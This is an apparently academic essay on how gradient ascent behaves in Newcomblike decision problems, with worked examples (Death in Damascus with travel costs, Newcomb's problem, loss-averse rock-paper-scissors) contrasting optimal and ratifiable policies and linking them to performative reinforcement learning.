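# Gradient ascent in Death in Damascus environments: unratifiable optima, saddle points and cycles

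## Death in Damascus and predictors that read probabilities

Death in Damascus is a decision problem in which a man must choose between two cities, while Death, who has predicted his choice, waits in the city where he expects the man to go. Philosophers use it to study choices that look wrong as soon as one has made them. It is also a small test case for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to earn more reward. Death responds to how likely the man is to choose each city, whereas most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. This difference changes both which behaviour is best and where learning ends.

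Gradient ascent, a standard learning method, changes the probabilities of the agent's actions in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward. In an environment where something reads those probabilities and responds, the policy with the highest average reward can be a mixture of two actions, one of which is worse than the other. Learning can also stall or cycle through the same policies.

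### The man who rode to Aleppo

Gibbard and Harper (1978) introduced the story to decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Older versions go back to the ninth century and probably further, as Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

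Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death follows an appointment book, written weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be. The entry is already written when he deliberates, so he cannot change it, but his going to a city is strong evidence that the book names it.

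Whichever city the man settles on, the other looks better. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), he values his life at $1,000, the journey costs $1, and Death never errs. If he is 90% sure that he will stay in Damascus, he must also be 90% sure that Death will be there. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 to him and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so he should flee. But as he grows confident that he will flee, he also grows confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and the same calculation then favours staying.

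Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes such an act as one "that is optimal if chosen". Neither city is a ratifiable choice, because deciding on one makes the other look better.

Whether tossing a coin helps the man depends on what Death can foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Causal Decision Theory* counts tossing a coin between the cities as a ratifiable option, assuming Death cannot predict how the coin will fall. In Soares and Levinstein's example, Death does know how it will fall, and the man dies either way. If Death foresees the act itself with accuracy c, the man survives with probability 1 − c in either city, so changing the coin's odds doesn't help. If Death knows only the odds, the man can survive half the time by tossing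 a fair coin. The mathematics below assumes that Death knows only the odds.

### Rewards that depend on the whole policy

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that determine, possibly at random, the next state and the reward from the current state and the agent's action. A policy, written π, gives the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. In a Markov decision process, the policy affects states and rewards only through the actions it produces.

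Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) relax this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their Newcomblike decision process, the rewards and the transitions between states may depend on the policy as well as on the state and the action. Two agents who take the same action in the same state can therefore receive different rewards because they had different probabilities of taking it. The rewards also have a definite value for actions that the policy never takes.

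The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot know which style it picked, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of day. In such a trial, careful driving may look clearly better. Once a whole fleet drives carefully and people know it, they start to cut the cars off, and careful driving does worse than it did in the trial. The other drivers are responding to the policy, and the model allows them to respond in any way, whereas game theory usually assumes that the other players choose their best reply.

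Here, a predictor is any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy itself and not only on the action taken. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor by a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy and returns the probabilities of the predictor's actions. The simplest predictor, a sampling predictor, draws one action from the agent's policy, independently of the action the agent really takes, and uses it as its prediction. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, a sampling Death goes to Damascus with probability p. In a more elaborate example from the paper, the predictor in effect runs three simulations of the agent and copies the majority with probability 5/6, which makes its response probability a cubic function of p.

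Bell and colleagues give a practical reason to consider predictors that sample. Even with a program's source code, one may be unable to work out its exact action probabilities, but one can always run it many times and count how often it takes each action. A predictor that works this way responds smoothly to small changes in the policy, which guarantees that some policy attains the highest expected reward. If the response can jump, there may be no best policy.

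For an environment with a single state, which is all the story needs, two quantities carry the analysis. The action value R(a, π) is the expected reward of action a when the predictor has responded to policy π. The expected return J(π) is the average of the action values, each weighted by the probability that π gives to the action:

J(π) = Σ π(a) R(a, π).

The policy affects J in two ways. It sets the weights on the action values, and it changes the action values themselves through the predictor. In a Markov decision process the policy only sets the weights, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, but with a predictor there may be no optimal deterministic policy.

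### The symmetric case

Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus pays 10 for survival and 0 for death, and their Death behaves as a sampling predictor. Let p be the probability of staying in Damascus. A man who stays survives if Death has gone to Aleppo, which happens with probability 1 − p. A man who flees survives if Death has gone to Damascus, which happens with probability p. So

R(Damascus, p) = 10(1 − p) and R(Aleppo, p) = 10p,

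and the expected return is

J(p) = p · 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 10p = 20p(1 − p).

| p | R(Damascus, p) | R(Aleppo, p) | J(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The slope of J is 20 − 40p, which is positive below p = 1/2 and negative above it, so J has a single peak at 1/2, where it equals 5. In the first and last rows, the agent is certain to choose one city and J is 0, but the other city would have given the full 10, which is the man's predicament in the story.

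At the peak, both cities are worth 5. Death knew only that the coin was fair, so a man whose coin sends him to Aleppo has no reason to wish it had sent him to Damascus. The best policy is therefore also the ratifiable one. This result may not generalize, because the game treats the two cities exactly alike, and a cost of travel would break that symmetry.

### The decision and the act

Ratifiability requires a distinction between what an agent decides and what it then does. Philosophers have drawn this distinction in several ways, often using claims about causation. A Newcomblike decision process already includes it, and Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action sampled from it as the act. One can then hold the decision and the predictor's response to it fixed, and ask whether a different act would have earned more reward.

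A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest action value, given the predictor's response to that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if, given that response, the actions it uses all have the same value, even if an unused action has a higher one. Any policy that always takes the same action is therefore weakly ratifiable, because it uses only one action. Always staying in Damascus is weakly ratifiable, with an expected return of 0, but only the even mixture is strongly ratifiable. From here on, "ratifiable" means strongly ratifiable.

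Every environment whose rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, as Bell and colleagues show by a fixed-point argument, and some have several. Take a game in which the agent and a sampling predictor both pick a or b, and the agent earns 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable, always choosing b is too, and so is choosing a with probability 1/3, where each action is worth 2/3. The expected returns of these policies are 2, 1 and 2/3. So a ratifiable policy can be a poor one. (Whether a rational agent must choose a ratifiable option is a matter on which philosophers disagree.)

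In Newcomb's problem, which gives these environments their name, the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable policy choose different actions. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one, and nothing otherwise. Bell and colleagues reduce the sums to 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent box, and have the predictor sample its prediction from the agent's policy. If p is the probability of taking only the opaque box, that action is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Taking both is therefore better by 5 at every p, but the expected return is p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1. The best policy always takes only the opaque box and earns 10, although taking both once the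 opaque box was full would have earned 15. This policy is therefore weakly but not strongly ratifiable. The strongly ratifiable policy always takes both boxes and earns 5.

An optimum can fail even the weak test. In another two-action example from Bell and colleagues, the first action has reward 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and the second has reward −100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first. Any departure from an even mixture lowers both rewards equally. The expected return is p − 100(p − 1/2)², which peaks at p = 101/200. The best agent therefore takes the second action almost half the time, even though the first would have earned 1 more each time.

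Which of these policies a learner finds depends on how it learns. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable. Such a learner therefore cannot converge to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in support of a different kind of agent, one that maximizes its worst-case expected reward. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, to further research.

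### Climbing the expected return

In gradient ascent on J, the learner uses only the slope of J at its current point. It measures that slope, takes a step uphill, longer where the slope is steeper, and repeats. It stops where the slope is zero.

Probabilities are awkward to move in this way, because a step might push one below 0 or above 1. The usual remedy is the softmax parameterization. The learner keeps a number θ for each action, a preference that may take any value, and converts the preferences into probabilities by

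π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ exp(θ_b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Raising one preference makes that action more likely and the others less so, and every probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. Bell and colleagues also discuss "softmax agents", but those put value estimates into a formula of this shape, whereas here the preferences are free quantities that the learner adjusts directly.

With two cities, only the difference between the preferences matters. If x is the preference for Damascus minus the preference for Aleppo, then p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the slope of J with respect to x is p(1 − p) times its slope with respect to p. Suppose the man starts at p = 0.9, where J = 1.8. The slope in p is 20 − 36 = −16, and the slope in x is 0.09 × (−16) = −1.44. If each step adds half the slope to x, the first step lowers x from 2.20 to 1.48 and p to 0.81, where J = 3.03. The next two steps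 take p to 0.63 and 0.48, and J rises to 4.67 and 4.99. The last of these steps goes slightly past the peak at p = 1/2, and further steps bring p closer to it.

This learner ends at a ratifiable policy, although its procedure isn't designed to find one. It follows the slope of J, which includes the effect of each change in p on where Death goes, without comparing the values of the two cities. Here the slope, 20 − 40p, happens to be twice the difference between the two action values, 10 − 20p, so J levels off where the cities are equally good. In Newcomb's problem, the slope is +5 at every p even though taking one box is worth 5 less than taking both, so the same procedure climbs towards a policy that is not ratifiable. These two cases leave open which environments have the property that climbing J leads to a ratifiable policy.

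## Finding the best policy and the ratifiable policies

For an environment with one state and two actions, a short calculation gives both the best policy and the ratifiable ones:

1. Write the predictor's response as a function of the policy.
2. Compute the action values R(a, π) from that response, and the expected return J(π) from the action values.
3. Find the highest point of J, which lies either where its slope is zero or at a deterministic policy.
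4. Find the ratifiable policies. These are the mixtures that make the two action values equal, and any deterministic policy whose action is at least as good as the other.

In step 3 the predictor's response changes with the policy. In step 4 we hold the response to a given policy fixed and compare the actions. Both steps gave an even mixture in the symmetric game, but they give different policies once travel has a cost.

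### A cost of travel

Suppose that survival pays 1 and death pays 0, and that the man pays c for the journey to Aleppo whether or not he survives. He stays in Damascus with probability p, and Death again samples from his policy. The action values are

R(Damascus, p) = 1 − p and R(Aleppo, p) = p − c,

and the expected return is

J(p) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(p − c) = 2p(1 − p) − c(1 − p).

The slope of J is 2 − 4p + c, which falls as p rises and reaches zero at p = 1/2 + c/4, so J has a single peak there. The two cities are equally good when 1 − p = p − c, which gives p = 1/2 + c/2. If c is below 1, neither deterministic policy is ratifiable. A man who is certain to stay earns 0 but would have earned 1 − c by fleeing, and one who is certain to flee earns −c but would have earned 1 by staying.

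With c = 0.2, the best policy stays with probability 0.55 and the ratifiable policy with probability 0.60. The table also lists the action gap, which here is the value of staying minus the value of fleeing, given Death's response to p.

| p | R(Damascus, p) | R(Aleppo, p) | Action gap | J(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.20 | −0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.405 |
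| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

At the peak, the man rides to Aleppo 45% of the time, although riding is worth 0.35 on average and staying is worth 0.45. But if he changes his policy to stay more often, Death also goes to Damascus more often. When p reaches 0.60, staying no longer has an advantage, and his return has dropped to 0.400.

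Rewriting J shows why the peak lies where it does. The two action values always add up to 1 − c, so a fair coin earns half of that, and

J(p) = (1 − c)/2 + (p − 1/2) × (action gap).

The man does better than a coin flip only if he favours Damascus while Damascus is still the better city. His gain over the coin is the distance of p from 1/2 multiplied by the gap, which is how much better Damascus is. The gain is zero at p = 1/2, where the distance is zero, and at the ratifiable policy, where the gap is zero. Between these points the gap shrinks linearly from c to 0, so the gain is largest halfway, where the distance is c/4 and the gap is c/2. The best policy therefore beats the ratifiable one by (c/4)(c/2) = c²/8, which is only 0.005 when c = 0.2.

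Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses the same kind of payoffs, with survival worth 10 and the journey reducing the payoff by 1. Dividing by 10 gives c = 0.1, so against a sampling Death the best policy flees with probability 0.475 and the ratifiable policy with probability 0.45. Khan reports that the causal decision theories of James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, in which a deliberating agent settles where the two acts look equally good, recommend fleeing with probability 0.474, but the payoffs in Khan's table make the acts equally good at about 0.45. Counting death in Aleppo as 0 instead of −1 gives 9/19, or about 0.474, which is close to the best policy's 0.475 only by coincidence.

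### Payoff matrices

The same calculation works for any game against a sampling predictor. Let M(a, b) be the reward for taking action a when the predictor has predicted b. For the travel-cost game, M is

| | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 1 − c | −c |

If π is the list of action probabilities, the action values are the entries of Mπ, and J = πᵀMπ. Raising an action's probability changes J in two ways. The agent takes the action more often, which changes J at a rate given by the action's entry in Mπ. The predictor also predicts the action more often, which changes J at a rate given by its entry in Mᵀπ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The gradient of J is therefore (M + Mᵀ)π.

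A policy is ratifiable if all the actions it uses have the highest entry in Mπ. At a best policy, all the actions in use have the highest entry in (M + Mᵀ)π, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability to an action with a higher entry. Cooper and colleagues state more generally that, for any differentiable predictor, J does not rise from a best policy in the direction of any single action. Policies that meet this condition are only candidates, so one still has to compare their returns.

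If M is symmetric, (M + Mᵀ)π = 2Mπ, so every best policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues use such a game, Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in their experiments. The return is 10 for surviving in either city, 0 for dying in Damascus and 5 for dying in Aleppo. If p is the probability of staying in Damascus, the expected return is 10(1 − p) for Damascus and 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p for Aleppo. These are equal at p = 1/3. The policy's expected return is J = 20p(1 − p) + 5(1 − p)², whose slope, 10 − 30p, is also zero at p = 1/3. Going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is therefore both optimal and ratifiable, with an expected return of 6.67.

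Bell and colleagues chose unequal payoffs to distinguish a learner that had reached the ratifiable policy from one that was still choosing almost at random. Their game cannot show whether a learner reaches the ratifiable policy rather than the best one, because the two are the same policy. The payoff for dying differs between the two cities, but these payoffs lie on the diagonal of the matrix, so the matrix is still symmetric. The travel cost, by contrast, makes the off-diagonal entries unequal, because surviving in Aleppo is worth 0.8 and surviving in Damascus is worth 1.

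With two actions, the off-diagonal entries of M also determine the action gap at a mixed optimum. The action gap is the first entry of Mπ minus the second. It always exceeds the corresponding difference in Mᵀπ by M(1, 2) − M(2, 1), and the two differences add up to zero at a mixed optimum, so the gap there is half of M(1, 2) − M(2, 1). In the travel-cost game, that is half of 1 − (1 − c), or c/2, as before.

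The two policies can also be understood through a game in which two players both have the payoffs M. Bell and colleagues point out that a policy π is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use π, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. The best policy is the one the players would choose if they had to use the same policy.

In another of Bell and colleagues' games, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one. The agent earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the agent. When the two moves differ, the agent is equally likely to win or lose, so it earns (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 on average. J is therefore −4.5 times the probability that the moves differ. An agent who always plays rock draws every round and earns 0, the highest possible return, but this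 policy is not ratifiable because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The ratifiable policy is the even mixture, under which the moves differ two thirds of the time and the agent earns −3 on average, the minimum of J.

### Optima that use a dominated action

In the travel-cost game with c = 0.2, fleeing is the better action whenever Death is in Damascus, because it saves the man. But the best policy can also use an action that is worse than the alternative wherever Death goes. This happens in the same game at some higher travel costs.

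Let c = 1.5, so that the journey costs more than survival is worth. A man who flees earns −0.5 if he lives and −1.5 if he dies, whereas a man who stays earns 1 or 0. Always staying is now the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 0. But J still peaks when he stays with probability 1/2 + c/4 = 0.875, which earns 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 − 1.5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.031. Under this policy, the man flees one day in eight even though every journey earns him a negative reward, because this also sends Death to Aleppo one day in eight, usually on days when the man is at home.

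Bell and colleagues' example of an optimum that fails even weak ratifiability has the same structure with larger stakes. Both actions lose 100(p − 1/2)², and the first earns 1 more. One way to build such an environment is to have a predictor draw two actions from the policy, pay the agent 25 if they differ and fine it 25 if they match. The draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average payment is 25(4p(1 − p) − 1) = −100(p − 1/2)². The agent receives an extra 1 if it takes the first action.

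Because the first action is better at every p, the only ratifiable policy is p = 1. An agent that follows it incurs the fine every time and earns 1 − 25 = −24. The return peaks at p = 0.505, where it is 0.505 − 100 × 0.005² = 0.5025. The best policy therefore earns about 24.5 more than the ratifiable one, compared with 0.005 more in the travel-cost game. The first action's one-point advantage doesn't limit how much an agent can lose by always taking it.

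Cooper and colleagues have an example that looks more like an ordinary social situation. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora, who forgets her earlier choice, has to decide twice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea earns 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

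F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

which is the cubic response of the three-simulation predictor described earlier.

Defecting earns Dorothea 2 more whatever Theodora does, so with Theodora's behaviour held fixed, always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 2 + 3 × (1/6)² ≈ 2.08. The expected return is J(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Cooper and colleagues find its maximum at p ≈ 0.88, where it is about 2.19. The slope is also zero at p ≈ 0.36, but J is at its lowest there, so solving for a zero slope is not enough for step 3.

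### Sharper and blunter predictors

So far Death has gone to Damascus with the same probability p that the man stays there. Let q(p) be Death's probability of going to Damascus under some other rule. Staying is then worth 1 − q(p), and fleeing is worth q(p) − c. These still add up to 1 − c, so the formula for J as a lean times a gap still holds, with an action gap of 1 + c − 2q(p). The gap is zero when q(p) = (1 + c)/2. With c = 0.2, Death therefore goes to Damascus 60% of the time under any mixed ratifiable policy, whatever rule he follows.

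Cooper and colleagues characterize the rules that a predictor can follow if it draws a fixed number of actions from the policy and reacts to them. The response must be a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written with no negative coefficients. Following the majority of three samples gives such a polynomial, q(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, but no rule of this kind can produce a square root. They also show that a predictor with enough samples can approximate any continuous response as closely as desired by estimating p from the samples and applying the response rule to the estimate. As the approximation improves, the best policies against it approach the best policies against the true rule. The optimum is therefore nearly the same whether a continuous predictor reads the probabilities directly or estimates them from many samples.

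Suppose that Death goes to each city half the time when p = 1/2, and let s be the slope of his response there. Near 1/2 the response is approximately 1/2 + s(p − 1/2), and the same steps as before give

- a ratifiable policy at 1/2 + c/(2s),
- a peak of J at 1/2 + c/(4s),
- an action gap of c/2 at the peak,
- and an advantage of c²/(8s) for the best policy over the ratifiable one.

A sampling Death has s = 1. A Death who samples 80% of the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise has s = 0.8, and his response is exactly linear. With c = 0.2, the peak moves to 0.5625 and the ratifiable policy to 0.625. As s falls further, the ratifiable policy reaches p = 1 at s = 0.2, where the peak is still at 0.75. Once s is 0.1 or less, Death reacts so weakly that always staying is both best and ratifiable.

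Sharper responses arise when Death takes several samples and goes where the majority points. For three samples, the response is q(p) = 3p² − 2p³, with a slope of 1.5 at 1/2. Solving 3p² − 2p³ = 0.6 gives a ratifiable policy at p ≈ 0.567. The slope of J is 1.2 − 2q(p) − (2p − 1) × 6p(1 − p), which is zero at p ≈ 0.533. The same equations for larger samples, solved numerically with c = 0.2, give the rest of this table:

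| Samples | Slope of the response at 1/2 | Best policy | Ratifiable policy | Action gap at the peak | Return at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.4050 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.533 | 0.567 | 0.100 | 0.4033 |
| 11 | 2.71 | 0.519 | 0.537 | 0.100 | 0.4019 |
| 101 | 8.04 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.100 | 0.4006 |

With more samples the two policies draw together and their returns become almost equal, but the action gap at the peak hardly moves. A Death with 101 samples leaves less than one percentage point between the best and the ratifiable probabilities of staying. Yet at the best policy staying is still worth about 0.45 and fleeing about 0.35. So a small distance between the policies is no evidence of a small action gap. (A sharp response can also make a learner with a fixed step size overshoot.)

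### A response that jumps

As the number of samples grows, the majority rule approaches a threshold at p = 1/2, with Death going to Damascus above it and to Aleppo below it. When p < 1/2, staying always saves the man, and J = p − 0.2(1 − p), which rises with slope 1.2. When p > 1/2, only fleeing saves him, and J = 0.8(1 − p), which falls with slope −0.8. The two lines meet in a peak at p = 1/2, where J = 0.4. This peak is a kink and the slope is never zero, so we can find the peak by comparing the slopes on either side.

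Whether this peak is ratifiable depends on what Death does when p is exactly 1/2. The man's return there is 0.4 whatever Death does, because he is equally likely to choose either city. But the peak is ratifiable only if the two cities are equally good, which requires Death to break ties by going to Damascus with probability 0.6. If Death tosses a fair coin, staying is worth 0.5 and fleeing 0.3, so the peak is not ratifiable. No other policy is ratifiable, because below 1/2 the man sometimes flees when staying is better, and above 1/2 he sometimes stays when fleeing is better.

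The figure of 0.6 is also the probability with which Death goes to Damascus in the equilibrium of a game against the man. In that game, Death can see p and wants the man's payoff to be as low as possible, and the threshold rule is Death's best reply. Bell and colleagues note that a policy can be ratifiable against such an opponent only if it is a maximin policy, one with the highest guaranteed return. Here the maximin policy is the fair coin, which earns 0.4 wherever Death goes.

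Bell and colleagues' existence theorem guarantees a ratifiable policy when rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy. With two actions and one state, there are three cases. If staying is at least as good as fleeing when p = 1, always staying is ratifiable. If fleeing is at least as good as staying when p = 0, always fleeing is ratifiable. Otherwise the action gap is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so by continuity it is zero at some p in between, and that policy is ratifiable. Against the threshold rule, the gap jumps from 1.2 to −0.8, so it may never equal zero.

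The general proof that a ratifiable policy exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It maps each policy π to the set of policies that use only the best actions given the predictor's response to π. When the action values are continuous, the theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, and that policy is ratifiable.

A jump in Death's response can also leave the man with no best policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if p is 0.7 or more, and to Aleppo otherwise. The man's return climbs towards 0.64 as p approaches 0.7 from below, then drops to 0.24 at 0.7, so every policy below the cutoff is worse than one slightly closer to it. The jump at the cutoff of 1/2 did not cause this problem, because a man who chooses each city equally often earns the same wherever Death goes.

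### A predictor that knows the act

These predictors know at most the odds of the man picking each city. Suppose instead that Death can read the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices, and so knows which city the man will pick. Staying then always earns 0 and fleeing always earns −c. Neither value depends on p, so the problem becomes an ordinary bandit, a one-state decision process with a fixed expected reward for each action. Since J = −c(1 − p), the best policy is to stay, and this policy also passes the formal test for ratifiability. If Death foresees the act with an accuracy of only 0.9, both values rise by 0.1 and both conclusions still hold.

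Bell and colleagues make the same point about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee, an ordinary Markov decision process describes the problem. In a variant that Cooper and colleagues discuss, the accuracy is 75%, so taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000, which makes one-boxing the better action.

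This agreement requires changing what an action value means. In the sampling game, R(Aleppo, p) is the reward for fleeing when Death has already responded to p. In the bandit, the value of fleeing includes Death's move to Aleppo, so the model can no longer express what the man would have earned by fleeing while Death was already waiting in Damascus, which is the question that troubles philosophers about the story. According to Khan, evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, recommends staying and saving the fare, while neither city is ratifiable under simple causal decision theory. A modeller who chooses the bandit has therefore decided in favour of staying before doing any calculation. Bell and colleagues prefer a predictor that reads the policy, because artificial agents can at least act pseudo-randomly, and others may be able to work out the agents' action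 probabilities from their source code.

### Performatively optimal and stable policies

The same two kinds of solution appear under other names in research on performativity, which studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines them for predictive models. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own use. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from using the stable one. A model may have either property without the other. In the paper's example of a biased coin whose bias responds to the prediction, the optimal and stable models are the same only if the strength of the response, ε, is zero.

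*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the definitions to policies. Deploying a policy π produces a Markov decision process M(π), with its own rewards and transitions. A policy π is performatively optimal if it earns at least as much in M(π) as any other policy π′ earns in M(π′). It is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in M(π). In an environment with one state, the performatively optimal policy is the best policy, and the performatively stable policies are the ratifiable ones.

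Mandal and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues but hold that Bell's setting, in which rewards depend randomly on the policy, does not lead to a notion of equilibrium. This seems mistaken for agents that care about expected rewards. One can replace the random rewards with their averages, and a ratifiable policy is then an equilibrium between the agent and its environment. Both existence proofs use Kakutani's theorem, which Mandal and colleagues apply under the assumption that rewards and transitions change at a limited rate as the policy changes.

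Their illustration has one state and two actions. If θ is the probability of action a, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. Whenever θ is positive, b is better, so the only stable policy is θ = 0, which earns 1/2 per step. The return per step is

J(θ) = θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ).

Mandal and colleagues note that the policy θ = 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8, more than the stable policy. Setting the slope ε(1 − 4θ) to zero shows that this policy is optimal. With ε = 0.2, it earns 0.525 and chooses a a quarter of the time, even though a is worth 0.45 and b is worth 0.55. It does so because choosing a makes b more valuable, much as fleeing makes Damascus safer.

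In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) say that earlier work aimed only at stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. They also say that an optimal policy must be a stationary point of the performative return, the counterpart of J, but that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. In the travel-cost game, for example, the optimal policy is at the peak of J, p = 0.55, which is not ratifiable. J has a slope of −0.2 at the ratifiable policy, p = 0.60, so that policy is not optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with predictive models in which methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest performative loss. Similarly, the only ratifiable policy in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors has the lowest return.

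With several states, ratifiability and stability can differ. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy globally stable if no rival policy would earn more in the environment that the policy has produced. Local stability compares actions only at the states the deployed policy visits, and assumes the agent follows that policy afterwards. For a single policy, this is the same as being ratifiable at the visited states. A policy can be locally but not globally stable even without a predictor. Suppose an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.5, or go out and then choose between rewards of 0 and 1. Its policy is to stay at home, but it would choose 0 if it ever went out. Going out is worth 0 under that policy, so staying at home is locally stable. A rival policy that goes out and chooses 1 earns more, so the agent's policy isn't globally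 stable.

Mandal's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) mainly studies environments whose response may jump, where a stable policy need not exist. The paper notes that jumps are common in practice because institutions act on cutoffs. For instance, a school may offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. The paper also recalls a case in which the optimal model is at 1/2 and no stable model exists. The man facing a threshold Death who breaks ties with a fair coin is in the same situation.

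For such cases, both papers allow the learner to draw a policy at random for each deployment. In the threshold game, suppose the man uses p = 0.51 on 60% of occasions and p = 0.49 on the other 40%, and that Death sees which policy he has drawn. Death is then in Damascus on 60% of occasions. If Death's locations were held fixed, always staying would earn 0.4 and always fleeing would earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The man himself earns 0.6 × 0.392 + 0.4 × 0.388 = 0.3904, so no fixed policy would have earned more than 0.0096 above this. Drawing from policies closer to 1/2 would shrink the shortfall.

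Mandal reports that such randomization achieves stability in performative prediction whatever the response. Mandal proves that it always achieves local stability in reinforcement learning, but that when transitions also depend on the policy, every mixture of policies stays a fixed distance from global stability in some environments. Whether randomization works also depends on what the environment can observe. Mandal assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for each episode. If Death saw only the man's overall probability of staying, 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.502, Death would go to Damascus every time.

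## Which gradient the learner follows

In the travel-cost game with c = 0.2, the best policy stays in Damascus with probability 0.55 and the ratifiable policy with probability 0.60. A learner that follows the gradient of J ends at 0.55. But learners usually have to estimate this gradient from the rewards they receive, and the standard estimate omits the policy's effect on the predictor. A learner that uses this estimate ends at 0.60.

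### The action gap and the reaction term

With two actions, J(p) = pR(1, p) + (1 − p)R(2, p), where p is the probability of action 1. By the product rule, the slope of J is

J′(p) = [R(1, p) − R(2, p)] + [pR′(1, p) + (1 − p)R′(2, p)],

where a prime marks a slope with respect to p. The first bracket is the action gap, the rate at which the agent gains by moving probability to action 1 while the predictor's response stays the same. The second bracket, the reaction term, is the rate at which the return changes because the predictor responds to the new p.

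In the travel-cost game, the action gap is 1.2 − 2p and the reaction term is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

| p | Action gap | Reaction term | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

At 0.55, the man's gain from choosing the better city more often equals his loss from drawing Death there. In an ordinary one-state decision process, the action values are constant, so the reaction term is zero and the slope of J equals the action gap.

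### What the score-function estimate leaves out

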